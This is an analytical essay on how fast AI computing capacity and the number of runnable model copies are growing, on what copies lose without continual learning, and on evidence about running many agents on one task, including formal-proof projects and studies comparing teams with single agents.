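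The stock of AI chips soon grows at the same rate as sales, because most of the chips are new. If annual sales rise 2.5-fold every year, the latest year's sales make up 60% of all the chips ever sold, and the stock also grows 2.5-fold a year. Two more years of 3.3-fold annual growth would multiply the world's computing power by about 11, compared with about 6 at 2.5-fold.

Growth in a single quarter can be far from the trend. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of computing power in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The number of chips rose by about 65%, so the average chip was about 20% more powerful.

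### Why agent capacity has grown faster than arithmetic

H100-equivalents are a poor measure of how many copies can run, because generating text depends heavily on memory and on communication between chips. Nvidia's H20, designed for export to China, counts as 0.15 of an H100, although its memory is slightly faster than the H100's. The measure can also overstate capacity. A rack of 72 GB300 chips does 50% more arithmetic than a rack of GB200s and has about 50% more memory, but it reads that memory no faster.

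Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, combines arithmetic speed, memory and communication between chips in an Inference Performance Index. Applying the index to chip sales, Li finds that capacity for agent work grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. The capacity to run agents per unit of arithmetic therefore grew about 1.8-fold.

A separate calculation in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) helps explain how the two can diverge. It models a rack of GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model with a trillion parameters. If 100 users each send 8,000 tokens and get 1,000 back, then at the chips' rated speeds the arithmetic takes 150 milliseconds and reading the memory takes 919. These steps overlap, so doubling the arithmetic speed would save no time, while doubling the memory bandwidth would halve the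 total. Arithmetic becomes the limit only above about 870 users.

Real systems are slower. To match 111 benchmark runs, Epoch AI had to assume that chips reach 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their memory bandwidth, and that every token takes a fixed 5 milliseconds for communication, scheduling and other overhead. With those corrections, the 100 users' answers involve about 0.2 seconds of arithmetic, 3 seconds of reading memory and 5 seconds of fixed delay. A new system with faster memory and better links could run many more copies at the same speed, even if its chips' rated arithmetic speed were no higher.

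Agents depend on memory even more than this example suggests because their contexts are long. SemiAnalysis reports that long conversations strain high-bandwidth memory so much that operators have to move some caches to slower memory or disks.

The growth rate of 4.6 times a year may not last, since it covers only one year. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that, over the longer run, arithmetic capacity grows 3.4 times a year and memory bandwidth 4.1 times. It expected the supply of tokens from a model of fixed size to grow about 3.4 times a year, because the slower-growing resource eventually becomes the limit. Epoch AI calculates the bandwidth figure by multiplying each chip's sales by its bandwidth. The result is approximate because Nvidia reports combined sales for the H100 and H200, which have different bandwidths.

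### The falling price of a fixed level of performance

Better models can also increase the number of copies, if a small new model can do what only a large one could do before. Prices reflect both this effect and cheaper hardware. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) finds that the cost of reaching a fixed score on a benchmark has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, which is about a 13-fold fall each year (0.53⁴ ≈ 0.08).

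*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) identifies the cheapest model that could reach each score at each date on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, the cheapest model that could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, was a version of OpenAI's o3, at about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 per question, about 725 times less.

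Prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics and 7- to 10-fold on games. They also fell much faster for new abilities than for old ones. When a model first reaches a score, the price of that score falls 75-fold a year, but two years later it falls only 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. An earlier estimate from Epoch AI ranged from 9- to 900-fold a year depending on the test and the score, so the 13-fold figure is best read as an average over very different cases.

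*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports a much smaller fall. After using benchmark scores to adjust 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models for quality, Zhu found that prices at constant quality fell by 0.73 log points a year, or about 2.1-fold. Much of the gap is probably because Zhu tracks prices across the whole market, while Roodman follows the cheapest model that reaches each score. A customer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model saves far more than one who pays a typical price.

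Zhu also found that the price per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use rose faster than the price per token fell. Roodman's figures already include the tokens used per question, but they are based on short exam questions, which may be a poor guide to long jobs. Benchmarks are a weak point in both studies. When Zhu left out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into models' training data, the ranking of models barely changed, but the estimated annual price change shifted by 0.49 log points.

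### Today's best model and tomorrow's

Multiplying hardware growth by the fall in price would count better hardware twice, because cheaper and faster chips are one reason the price fell. It's safer to start from spending. Epoch AI finds that chip performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023. It also calculates that a GB300 from 2025 does about 37 times as much per dollar as Nvidia's P100 did in 2016, so the longer trend is also about 49% a year.

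If arithmetic capacity grows 2.6-fold in a year and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much of it, spending grows by:

2.6 ÷ 1.49 ≈ 1.74

If spending grows 1.74-fold and the price of today's best performance falls 13-fold, that spending can pay for 1.74 × 13 ≈ 23 times as many copies with the same ability. Multiplying 4.6 by 13 would give about 60, which is too high.

The number of copies of whatever model is best at the time grows much more slowly. It depends on how much hardware each new model needs. If the best model always needs the same hardware per copy, the number grows 4.6-fold a year. If each year's best model needs twice as much as the last, it grows only 2.3-fold. A company that can run a million copies of today's best model, and whose hardware and spending grow at these rates, would then have the following choices:

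| What the company runs | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Models that match today's best | 23 million copies | More than 500 million |
| The newest model, same hardware per copy | 4.6 million | 21 million |
| The newest model, hardware per copy doubling yearly | 2.3 million | 5.3 million |

After two years, the company could run about 25 to 100 times as many copies of a model with today's level of ability as of its newest model. A forecast that assumes 500 million copies of the newest model would therefore badly overstate what the company could do.

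The top row is the least certain. Better hardware accounts for a factor of about 1.5 in the 13-fold fall in price if only arithmetic per dollar is counted, or 2.6 if the improvement in the Inference Performance Index is counted as well. The remaining factor of 5 to 9 comes from smaller models, better training, more efficient software and changes in profit margins. Lower margins make copies cheaper but don't increase the number that can be run. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI earns a gross margin of about 50% on its models, so giving up all of that profit would halve the price once. Selling below cost could lower prices further. Nils Lehr, a reader commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, argued that investors' willingness to cover losses may account for part of the decline.

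With Zhu's 2.1-fold fall in price, the same spending would buy only about 3.6 times as many copies a year. The 4.6-fold growth in agent capacity would allow more than that, even if models did not improve. This may be because sellers kept some of their savings, in which case prices would understate how many copies the hardware can run.

### Demand for tokens

Growing capacity does not free up chips for new uses if demand grows faster. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing about 10-fold a year, roughly three times as fast as supply. Google recently reported processing 1.2 billion tokens per second, and the total for all providers may be about 5 billion. Both figures have grown roughly 10-fold a year, although they probably include input tokens. A growing share of demand comes from agents. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued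 at public prices, has recently doubled about every month. A year of monthly doubling would multiply that use by 4,096, so the pace can't last long.

Whether supply is already short depends on how much text each request contains. Epoch AI calculated what all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, could produce when running Kimi K2.6:

| Input per request | Output tokens per second |
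|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million |

For comparison, Epoch AI estimated how many tokens programmers might use. Meta's staff averaged very roughly a million output tokens each per day, and some Apple engineers could spend up to $300 a day, enough for about 25 million tokens from Kimi K2.6. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used tokens at these rates, together they would need between 200 million and 4 billion per second. With 128,000-token inputs, the chips could meet the low end of that range but not the high end. If demand grows 10-fold while supply grows 3.4-fold, demand would catch up with supply even at the low end in about ten months.

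These figures are rough because nobody outside the companies knows how large the models behind the token counts are. They also measure growth rather than the level of demand, so Li and Bye could still be right that many agents would have no work.

A shortage makes companies ration copies, even though the chips can run as many as before. Anthropic has lowered usage limits at busy times and encouraged customers to work at other hours. Epoch AI expects large models to become more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller ones. That would raise the total number of copies, but a smaller share would be copies of the best models.

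### Who has the chips, and how fast they can get more

Epoch AI estimates that the leading labs used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. Some of that went to research and training, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) tracks separately from inference for five large developers.

The leading labs' share of the world's computing power is rising. OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year, while the world's total tripled in 2025. If all the leading labs outgrew the total by that much, a 25% share would reach 100% in about five years. After that, their capacity could grow only as fast as the world's.

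Cost could stop this growth sooner. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Two more years of fourfold growth would raise Anthropic's annual spending rate from almost $40 billion to about $640 billion.

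Electric power and construction also limit how fast capacity can grow. The largest AI data centres already draw almost a gigawatt, enough for roughly a million American homes. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity in 2025 and expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12, its power supply will grow about 2.5-fold a year, compared with threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. Some outside forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026. Epoch AI thinks this would allow another year of roughly fourfold growth in computing power, because newer chips do more with each watt. With the same efficiency gains, a company that only doubled its power supply in a year would get a bit less than three times the computing power.

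Burke (2026) reports in *SC26* that the difficulty of building gigawatt-scale sites has helped push scientific-computing customers towards smaller systems. The leading AI companies have far more money to spend on sites and power, so this is only weak evidence about them. Even with power and buildings ready, the supply of high-bandwidth memory would limit how many chips they could get.

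## What copies lose by not learning on the job

More chips allow more copies, but ordinary copies lack continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience after training, because their parameters stay fixed. A copy can still learn within a session, which researchers call in-context learning. If a user rewrites its first few paragraphs, the corrections become part of the context, and the next paragraph is usually better. But the corrections are held only in the context window and its cache, so once the session ends, the next copy starts from the same parameters as before. *Nested Learning*, a Google paper (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025), compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which a person keeps old memories but cannot form lasting new ones.

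### A workforce without experience

In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argues that large companies had not rebuilt their work around language models because the models don't learn on the job. Patel had spent over a hundred hours building tools to tidy interview transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays. These are short language tasks that ought to suit a language model, but Patel rated the results five out of ten. On many tasks the models may start out better than an average person, but they don't improve with practice. Patel's human editors became very good by noticing small things and working out what the audience liked.

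Patel compares using a model to teaching the saxophone to a series of beginners. Each student tries once, makes a mistake and leaves, and the teacher writes down what went wrong for the next student. However good the notes become, no student learns to play. Patel concluded that if AI progress had stopped in mid-2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have disappeared. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had said on Patel's podcast that even if progress stopped, most white-collar work would be automated within five years, because data on office tasks is valuable and fairly easy to collect. The two disagree about whether training on many examples of a job can replace experience in one particular job.

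The problem gets worse as the number of copies rises. If a model makes a certain mistake in 1% of jobs, a million copies that each do ten jobs a day will make it 100,000 times a day. Correcting a copy helps only in that session, so the copies make the mistake as often on the hundredth day as on the first. A million new employees would start with a variety of mistakes, and most would stop making one after a correction or two.

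Counts of human-equivalents usually leave out on-the-job learning, because they are based on self-contained tasks for which knowledge of a particular firm hardly matters. If experience doubles a person's output, a million copies that each match a new employee produce only as much as 500,000 experienced employees, and a firm staffed entirely by such copies would have no experienced workers.

Agents also fail for reasons other than inexperience. When an agent fails at a job that takes a person three hours, it has usually planned badly or become confused. A person would not learn much in three hours either. Models have become far more capable since 2025 even though continual learning remains unsolved, which suggests that other weaknesses were holding them back on many tasks then.

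In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects superintelligence by 2030 but still thinks the models learn poorly. Replying to critics later that month in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) repeats that missing learning abilities make the models less productive, and says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor". Patel has changed the estimate of how long this weakness will last. In 2025 Patel gave even odds that AI would learn white-collar work on the job as well as a person by 2032. By November 2026 Patel thought that AI research, like mathematics, offered enough easily checked results for models to automate it despite their narrowness. Automated research could then make as much progress in one year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6, and produce systems as generally capable as people.

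### If copies could pool what they learn

Copies that did learn on the job would have an advantage no human workforce has. Patel points out that they could combine their lessons, so one AI would in effect learn every job in the economy at once. It might become a superintelligence quite quickly, even if its algorithms got no better. Epoch AI likewise argues that millions of digital workers who shared what they learned would accumulate knowledge much faster than people do.

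A million copies working for one day gain a million working days of experience, or 4,000 years at 250 days a year. If they shared it perfectly, every copy would have all of it the next morning. The useful gain would be much smaller, because many copies would learn the same lessons.

*What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay Patel developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, imagines how a company might do this. A central model sends out specialised copies of itself and reabsorbs what they learn from customers, engineering decisions and markets through written summaries, shared internal representations or edits to its own parameters. Human firms spend years teaching each employee because nobody can copy knowledge from one brain to another. The essay puts the chance that its picture is roughly right at only 25%, and it assumes AI that can already do almost anything a person can.

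Its claim that such a firm would preserve every bit of tacit knowledge goes well beyond current methods. Written summaries leave things out, internal representations take up a lot of memory, and changing a model's parameters can damage its other abilities. Competition is also an obstacle, because a law firm would not want its copies to share what they know with a rival's copies.

### Longer contexts

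A model with a long enough context window might not need to change its parameters to learn on the job. Employers often say that new staff take six months or more to become productive, and perhaps the window could hold all the experience from those months. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (Patel, June 2026) describes this view and then argues against it. According to the essay, models in training learn about a millionth as much from each example as people do. But developers pay for training only once, and models have been getting better at learning within a session.

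The essay's main objection is the cost in memory. Llama 3 70B adds 320 kilobytes to its cache for every token of context. In training, it stored only about 0.075 bits per token:

(70 billion parameters × 16 bits) ÷ 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.075 bits

The cache therefore uses about 35 million times as much space per token. At 240,000 tokens of verbal thought a day, six months of work (about 125 days) comes to 30 million tokens. One copy's cache would then take up 9.6 terabytes, about the memory of nine eight-chip H200 servers. A system that read the whole cache for every token at 64 terabytes per second, the speed of the imaginary eight-chip system described earlier, would write fewer than 7 tokens per second, slower than a person thinks in words. An agent that used tokens at GPT-5's rate on software tasks would need a window of 100 million to 1 billion tokens.

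Newer designs make the idea less far-fetched. DeepSeek V4 Pro's cache is roughly 2% as large as that of an older layout, a reduction that would shrink the 9.6 terabytes to about 190 gigabytes. A firm might pay for that much memory to keep one very experienced copy.

The copy would also have to make good use of such a long record. Dario Amodei told Patel that models may get worse at long contexts if developers train them on short ones. The essay cites this as a sign that skills practised on short jobs do not fully carry over to long ones. But training on longer contexts might fix the problem, so the remark is weak evidence of a lasting limit.

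Long contexts make experience easy to duplicate but hard to merge. An operator can copy the cache of one experienced session to start a thousand new ones. But giving one copy the experience of a thousand different sessions would require joining their records, and a thousand six-month records total 30 billion tokens.

### Notes, summaries and retrieval

When the context window fills up in coding tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code, the model writes a summary of the session so far and continues from that, a process called compaction. Patel found in 2025 that Claude Code would often undo a hard-won optimisation after compaction because the summary left out the reason for it. Software is probably a favourable case, since most of the work survives in the code.

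Memory tools let an agent write notes to a file and read them at the start of its next session. Retrieval software stores full records of past work, searches them for passages that resemble the current task and adds the best matches to the agent's context. Retrieval keeps details that a summary would drop, but it fails if the search misses the right passage or if nothing in the task suggests looking for it.

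All of these methods give the model more text without changing the model itself. That works well for a fact or a rule, such as a client's preferred spelling. Patel argues in the June essay that it cannot build new skills, for the same reason that a person cannot learn the saxophone from written notes. The analogy may be too strong, because a language model already has a great deal of relevant skill and often needs only to know how a particular firm wants a job done.

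*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested whether memory systems help. It gave frontier models sequences of expert-checked tasks in areas including software engineering, database querying, epidemiological forecasting and strategic games, and scored the gain from experience separately from what the models could already do. The agents often read too much into their latest observations or failed to reuse what they had learned on earlier tasks. Leaving earlier work in the context beat the dedicated memory systems. A likely reason is that a memory system has to select what to keep before anyone knows what will matter later. The advantage of leaving everything in the context would disappear once the record became too long for the window.

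Notes do seem to help with parts of a job. An advertisement on the page for Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, describes Grok Bot reading interview transcripts and suggesting edits and clips, using a file of Patel's preferences. Picking clips was among the tasks at which AI had disappointed Patel in 2025. An advertisement is poor evidence of quality, and two months later Patel still said GPT-6 could not do the editor's whole job.

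### Training on experience

A developer can also fine-tune a model on records of its own work. This stores the lessons in the parameters, where they last and take up no context. But the same parameters support many abilities, so adjusting them for a new task can weaken old ones, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

Training also needs a lot of data. A person may learn plenty from one session, but current methods need more than that to train a model. Products that learn in use have therefore learned one thing from a very large number of users. *The next big breakthrough* gives the example of Cursor Tab, a feature that suggests edits to programmers. It uses more than 400 million requests a day to learn which suggestions they accept.

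How much a model forgets depends partly on what the training rewards. The crudest method trains it to reproduce the transcript of a session, most of which is irrelevant to doing the job better. Reinforcement learning changes only what affects the result, but it needs a score for each attempt.

*The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* presents on-policy self-distillation as more promising. The model first attempts a task as the "student", without the session's context. The same model, given that context, acts as the "teacher" and calculates how likely it would have been to choose each token of the attempt. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The method needs no outside score and gives feedback on every token. However, if the student makes an early mistake, the rest of its attempt follows a path the teacher would never have taken, and the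 feedback becomes much less useful. One proposed remedy is for the teacher to rewrite the attempt from the mistake onwards.

The essay expresses the hope that such updates would be small enough to leave other abilities intact. Charlie O'Neill, who runs model training at the company Baseten, was less optimistic on Patel's podcast that September. *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a news report by 张 on the discussion, reports him as saying that both supervised fine-tuning and on-policy distillation cause catastrophic forgetting after hundreds of small updates. Reinforcement learning preserves general abilities better because it barely changes the parameters, but for the same reason it adds little new knowledge. Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra added that a model trained indefinitely from the same base eventually stops improving, so developers end up training a new one. These accounts are weaker evidence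 than a controlled experiment, but they count against the hope that self-distillation has already solved the problem.

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is more optimistic. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he thinks catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm that keeps resetting a few of a network's least useful units. Its original purpose was to keep a network able to learn new things, which is a different problem from retaining what it already knows.

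A more speculative method would have a model build simulations of its own work and practise in them. *The next big breakthrough* calls this dreaming and cites EfficientZero, a game-playing program that plays dozens of simulated steps for each step in the real game. After two hours with an unfamiliar Atari game, it would probably beat a person given the same time. An office is far harder to simulate than an Atari game. Sutton and Khurram Javed, who have founded a company to build agents that learn continuously, call synthetic data "a big mistake" because they think the world is vastly more complex than any simulator.

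### Parameters that change during use

Behrouz and colleagues propose building learning into the model's architecture. In a standard model, they point out, attention adapts to every new token, while the feed-forward networks never change after training. The brain works at many speeds between these extremes. Their continuum memory system replaces each feed-forward network with several that update at different rates. The fast ones adapt quickly but soon forget, while the slow ones store more lasting knowledge. Because knowledge passes between them, the model can partly recover what it has forgotten.

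Behrouz and colleagues' test model, Hope, combines this memory with a component that learns how to update itself. They report promising results on learning a new language, learning to recognise new categories and answering questions about unfamiliar documents. These tasks are much simpler than learning an occupation. *The next big breakthrough* suggests that architecture is probably not the main obstacle, since several workable designs exist, and that the harder problem may be deciding what a model should learn from a session.

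Learning on the job could also reduce the number of copies a company can run. Batching works because copies share the same parameters. Suppose each copy of the imaginary model from earlier changes 1% of its 100 gigabytes of parameters, so that every copy needs its own gigabyte. With 300 copies in a batch, the chips have to read 400 gigabytes per token instead of 100, before counting any caches. Keeping one altered version per firm would add much less data to read than keeping one per copy, and it would let all of a firm's copies use what any one of them learned.

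### Measuring improvement over repeated work

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests whether agents improve over a series of assignments. More than 50 experts wrote 120 tasks covering 89 professional roles. Each task has five levels that build on earlier work, and an agent must pass each level to unlock the next. The best system passed 47.7% of the levels and completed all five in 23.3% of tasks.

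These scores are low, but they do not measure how much the system learned. A system that passed each level it reached 75% of the time, regardless of experience, would complete all five in 24% of tasks and clear 46% of the levels, almost exactly the reported result. The later levels may also be harder, so the system could have learned something even if its pass rate stayed steady. To find out, an experimenter would have to give the later levels to a copy without the earlier experience.

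*ContinualSkillBench* (2026) compares the performance of agents that can build up skills across subtasks with that of agents that do each subtask independently. It has five series of 100 subtasks, arranged by difficulty and by how much skills from one could help with another. After each subtask, an agent in the first group gets feedback and can write or revise reusable skills for later ones.

Even that comparison can mislead if the subject is familiar. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) points out that an agent that improves may have learned a new rule or just recalled something from its training after a few hints. The benchmark therefore uses environments with unfamiliar rules. This makes it better evidence of learning but less like ordinary work, where recalling the right knowledge is just as useful as learning it.

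*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) studies agents that do a sequence of machine-learning research projects. In each project, the agent proposes a model, writes and runs the code, and chooses its best solution within a fixed budget. The paper measures how earlier projects change where the agent starts, what it explores and how well it finishes. Measuring these separately is useful because experience could help an agent start well but make it less likely to try anything new.

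### Frequent retraining and good notes

Many developers would reply that models do learn from experience, but only between versions, which may be just a few months apart. 张 reports O'Neill as saying that Cursor tests an updated version of Composer, its coding model, every five hours and deploys it if it scores better on an internal benchmark. The researchers on Patel's podcast expected the interval between new models in general to shrink from about three months to a week, a day and finally an hour, and would then consider continual learning solved.

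This reply is largely right about mistakes that many users encounter. The million copies described earlier would repeat their mistake about 9 million times in three months, but only about 21,000 times in five hours. An update that fixes the mistake improves every copy at once. In another essay, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel accepts that teaching a common skill once in training makes more sense than having every copy relearn it for each customer.

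*What comes next with reinforcement learning* distinguishes frequent model releases from true continual learning, in which a model detects how it failed and updates its own parameters. The difference matters most for knowledge that only one firm needs. A single firm produces little data, may want to keep it private and often changes how it works. Notes can record the firm's rules and the reasons for past decisions. But neither notes nor a shared update can easily supply an editor's feel for what a particular audience enjoys, which takes practice and is hard to put into words. How much copies lose by not learning on the job depends largely on how much paid work requires this kind of skill, which is uncertain.

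Faster retraining also cannot speed up the experience a model needs to learn from. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* gives the examples of building a business, winning court cases and running an election campaign. The results may take months or years, and nobody can replay the same campaign a thousand times to see which decision mattered. A person has to learn from a few such attempts, and so would a model, even if its developer retrained it every hour.

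## What is gained by setting many copies on one task

Copies that never learn from their work can still combine their efforts on a single problem. An operator can give every copy the whole problem and keep the best attempt, or form the copies into a team. Separate attempts need no communication between copies, but a person or program has to recognise a good result. A team can finish a job too large for any one copy, but its members have to divide the work, keep track of one another and fit the pieces together.

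### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

At p = 10%, ten attempts raise the chance of success to 65%, and 50 attempts raise it above 99%.

Identical copies usually do worse than this across a set of problems, because they all find the same problems hard. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that the formula gives only an upper bound when p is an average and attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. An average of 10% can describe very different models:

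| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% on every problem | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% |
| Spread smoothly around 10% | 10% | 52% | 90% |
| 19% on about half of the problems, zero on the rest | 10% | 46% | 53% |

Bay and Yearick convert the correlation ρ between attempts into an effective number of independent attempts, n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ), which never exceeds ten at ρ = 0.1. This number correctly describes how precisely n attempts measure a model's average score, but *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) shows that it doesn't determine the chance of at least one success. The last two rows of the table both have a correlation of 0.1, and treating the attempts as ten independent ones would give both a ceiling of 65%, but the true ceilings are 100% and 53%. The ceiling depends on how many problems the model has no chance of solving,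 and running more copies of the same model doesn't change that number.

A correct attempt is also useless if nobody can tell which one it is. Software can test code or check a formal proof, but most questions have no checker, and the usual substitute is a majority vote. Suppose copies give the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time. Among 100 attempts, at least one will almost certainly be right, but the wrong answer will almost certainly win the vote, and more attempts make that more likely. Bay and Yearick find that votes settle within a few dozen attempts.

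An unreliable checker causes a similar problem. If one attempt in 1,000 is right and the checker passes 1% of wrong attempts, 1,000 attempts yield about one right answer and ten wrong ones that pass the check.

Using different models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Errors overlapped more between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when they came from different companies. Copies of one model share all their parameters, so their errors probably overlap even more.

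A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that 98.4% of its questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone.

### Teams that write formal proofs

Teams of agents have had their largest successes in formal proof, which means rewriting a mathematical argument in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that dozens of Claude agents produced the theorem's first complete computer-checked proof in 11 days in August 2026. They wrote about 6 billion tokens, including 13 million lines of Lean, and the finished proof contains about 29,500 intermediate theorems. For comparison, *Prove2Me* (2026) notes that a human-led project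 to formalize the same theorem has funding for five years.

The agents followed a simplified version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Andrew Wiles published in 1995, so they did not have to discover a proof themselves. According to Anthropic's timeline of the run, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote no mathematics and no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the theorem. One researcher, Tianyi Peng, occasionally told the agents which parts to do first.

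The agents' early attempts failed because they lost track of the state of the project. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a shared graph of the theorems to prove and links each one to the smaller theorems it depends on. An agent can look up which unproved theorems are ready and start on one without asking the others.

Formal proof suits this arrangement because an agent can use a theorem if it knows the exact statement, without knowing how another agent proved it. Lean checks each piece separately, so a faulty proof can't get into the finished work. Agents can also build on a statement before anyone has proved it. If the statement turns out to be false, the work that relies on it is wasted, so the Claude agents usually checked one another's statements first and caught several false ones early.

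This freedom matters because mathematical arguments have long chains of dependence. *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026), a news report on the Chinese project FormaTheoria, describes a proof with 30,298 statements whose longest chain has 458 levels. If agents had to prove the statements in order, and each took equally long, even an unlimited number of agents could finish at most about 66 times as fast as one (30,298 ÷ 458). Agents that can assume a statement and prove it later don't face that limit. In practice, running independent tasks in parallel sped FormaTheoria up 4.2-fold, though changes that could affect the whole project were still made one at a time.

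In October 2026 the company Axiom Math finished formalizing an even larger proof, that of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of agents wrote about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. They also exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the published record that had to be resolved.

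People played a larger part in this project than in the Fermat proof. Axiom's engineers and mathematicians directed the agents, and Cureton, Ilin and colleagues list 31 contributors in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* and publish the blueprint that the agents started from. The 24 days are therefore how long a skilled group of people took working with agents, excluding any time people spent preparing the blueprint.

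### A thousand agents on the same theorem

Anthropic later repeated the Fermat proof with 1,000 agents running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that they finished in 28.7 hours, about nine times as fast as the first team, used a third of the tokens and wrote a proof one-seventh as long. Nobody steered them during the run. One agent led and 999 helped, and they used an ordinary shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work.

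The larger team accounts for only part of the speed-up. Its agents also ran on a newer model and started with a list of 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the approach and 47 lemmas that the first team had already proved. They needed a third of the tokens, which by itself would have made the job about three times as fast.

The other factor of three came from writing more tokens per second. The first team averaged about 6,300 tokens per second in total, and the second, with at least ten times as many agents, averaged only about 19,000. The second team's agents averaged 19 tokens per second each, less than a fifth of the 103 that Artificial Analysis measured for a single stream of the released model. They probably spent much of the run reading or waiting for Lean, the lead or one another.

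Large teams have also written software, which programmers can likewise divide into parts and test. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini reports that 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler over nearly 2,000 sessions for $20,000. The compiler can build the core of the Linux operating system.

### Teams compared with single agents

None of these projects shows how well one agent would have done with the same resources. To find out, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran 260 combinations of model, task and team design, giving single agents and teams the same tools, instructions and computing budget. They tried four kinds of team, including one whose members worked independently, one with a central coordinator and one whose members debated as equals. The table gives the change in average score relative to a single agent:

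| Task | Single agent's score | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

Across all the tasks, teams did 0.3% worse on average than single agents. In financial analysis, one agent could read company filings while another followed the news and a third assessed the effect on operations. In the Minecraft tasks, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and crafted the object. Teams gave each step to a different agent and spent much of their budget on messages.

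Communication generally took a lot of computation. Independent teams used 58% more computation than a single agent, and teams that combined a coordinator with direct messages between members used 515% more.

Kim, Gu and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent could do more than about 45% of the tasks, because there was less left to gain. This threshold is less well supported than the differences between tasks, because the statistical effect behind it disappears after a standard correction for related data points, as Yang and Shi (2026) point out in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*

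Yang and Shi tested the rule on customer service, using about 7,950 simulated conversations. A team made up of a coordinator, a database agent and a policy adviser did worse than a single agent in 12 of the 13 valid comparisons. The average loss in the main analysis was 28 percentage points. Without a budget limit, the team at best matched the single agent while using 5.5 times as many tokens. Part of the loss came from a flaw in the team's design. The coordinator couldn't see the specifications of the tools it was planning to use, and when the database agent was ordered to change records, it failed to follow the order exactly about three-quarters of the time.

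Poor design is a common problem. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Stoica, 2025) covers more than 1,600 annotated runs from seven popular systems and identifies 14 kinds of failure, grouped under system design, misalignment between agents and weak checking of results. Better designs could therefore make teams more useful. Kim, Gu and colleagues also tested teams of at most four agents, using models from 2025, so their results are weak evidence of how a thousand agents on a current model would perform.

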